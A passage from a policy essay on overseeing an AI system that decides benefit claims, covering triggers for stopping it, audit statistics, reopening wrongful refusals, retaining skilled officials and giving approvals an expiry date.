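| Answers to the fixed test claims change without explanation | The agency restores the previous version or stops the system | Any senior technician |
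| The law changes and nobody has tested the system on the new rule | Officials decide the claims affected from the day the rule applies | Chief lawyer |
| The approval reaches its expiry date | The system's authority ends | Nobody needs to |

The agency can't sensibly stop the system after one severe error. In the earlier example, officials make 100 such errors a year and the system would make 70. The audits would find three or four of those 70 on average, and eight or more in only about 3% of years. If the system were making 200 a year, the audits would find eight or more in 78% of years.

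Those who can stop the system should not report to the manager whose budget depends on it. One person should be able to stop it with a phone call, but restarting it should require a written decision, supported by new evidence, from someone at least as senior as the official who approved the transfer of authority.

The Automated Vehicles Act makes a similar distinction. The transport secretary may suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while an inquiry takes place, but must be satisfied that grounds exist before withdrawing it without the responsible company's agreement. The suspension generally can't outlast the inquiry, which protects the company from losing its business because of an unproven suspicion. An agency's AI system has no comparable interest, so if the agency's inquiry can't establish whether the system is safe, officials should continue making the decisions themselves.

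### Reopening past decisions

When the agency stops the system, people it has already wrongly refused still don't have their money. Suppose a fault raised wrongful denials from 5 to 12 in every 100 claims and lasted two months. The system would have decided about 16,700 claims and refused about 7,800, including 2,000 wrongly. Having officials read all the refusals would cost $234,000, or about $117 per corrected mistake if they found every one.

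The agency should do this without waiting for appeals, since many people never appeal. It should go back to the last test that would have revealed the fault, not just to the day someone noticed it. If no earlier test would have revealed it, the agency has to go back to the version's first day. It could start with the claims that a corrected version would grant, so that those people are paid soonest, but officials should still read the rest, because the corrected version may share some of the old one's mistakes.

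This is possible only if the agency has kept each claimant's documents and a record of which version decided the claim. The agency also needs legal power to change an old decision after the time limit for appeals has passed. It should show more restraint with wrongful grants, because someone who gave honest answers has probably spent the money, and Robodebt showed the danger of demanding repayment in bulk.

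Courts may face the same problem on a larger scale. Caputo points out that setting aside every decision a flawed system has made could leave millions of people's cases unresolved, including many that the flaw did not affect. Courts could instead send the matter back to the agency while the decisions remain in force. For refusals, that would be fair only if the agency had a deadline and the people refused received payments in the meantime. Caputo accepts that a court may have to set the decisions aside if the system has systematically denied benefits to eligible people.

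### Keeping officials who can do the work

An agency can't withdraw authority from an AI system if no officials are left to take over its decisions. The benefits agency started with 200 officials, each deciding 500 claims a year. If it keeps 20 and then has to stop the system completely, its backlog will grow by 7,500 claims a month. Its managers will know this when monitoring detects a fault, and may keep the faulty system running rather than have none.

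The system refuses about 40,000 claims a year, so 80 officials could take over all the refusals while it continued to grant claims. In normal times, ten of them could carry out the audit, and others could handle appeals and the claims the system passes on. Eighty officials may be more than the agency hoped to pay for, but it should include their cost when it first compares the system with the existing service. The plan wouldn't cover a fault that also affected grants. For that, the agency might need former officials on call and emergency payments.

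Officials also need practice. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that when doctors worked without AI, they detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may explain part of the fall. The benefits agency could guard against lost skills by sending a random 5% of new claims to officials to decide without the system. This would take the time of ten officials, but it would also let the agency compare the system with how officials decide now, rather than how they decided several years ago.

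### Why authority outlasts its evidence

Even a well-designed alarm may not be enough, because evidence usually goes out of date without any event that would set it off. The supplier updates the model, the legislature amends a rule, and claimants learn what to write. Each change may be small, and the old trial can stop applying without anyone deciding that it has.

After the transfer, the burden of proof tends to shift from the agency, which had to show that the system was better than its officials, to anyone who wants to end the arrangement, who must show that it is worse. That may be hard to show if the agency no longer measures how well officials would do. Withdrawal is also harder because the finance ministry has already spent the savings. The supplier may have made switching expensive, so Caputo would have agencies insist on contracts that let them inspect the system and move their data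 elsewhere.

Regulators often let old approvals continue, sometimes for good reasons. The FAA allows manufacturers to reuse unmodified software approved under earlier standards if its safety level is high enough and its record in service is acceptable. This makes sense for a part that does the same job in another aircraft, but benefits law and claimants change much more than the physics of flight. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also exempted most high-risk systems already in use until their design changed significantly, and gave those intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

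The simplest remedy is an expiry date. The benefits agency could approve its system for 12 months, after which officials would automatically resume deciding claims unless the agency renewed the approval. To renew it, the agency would have to publish the past year's audit, a comparison of the system's decisions with those its officials made over the same period, and the results of new adversarial tests on the version then in use. The official who signed the original approval should not be the only one to sign the renewal.
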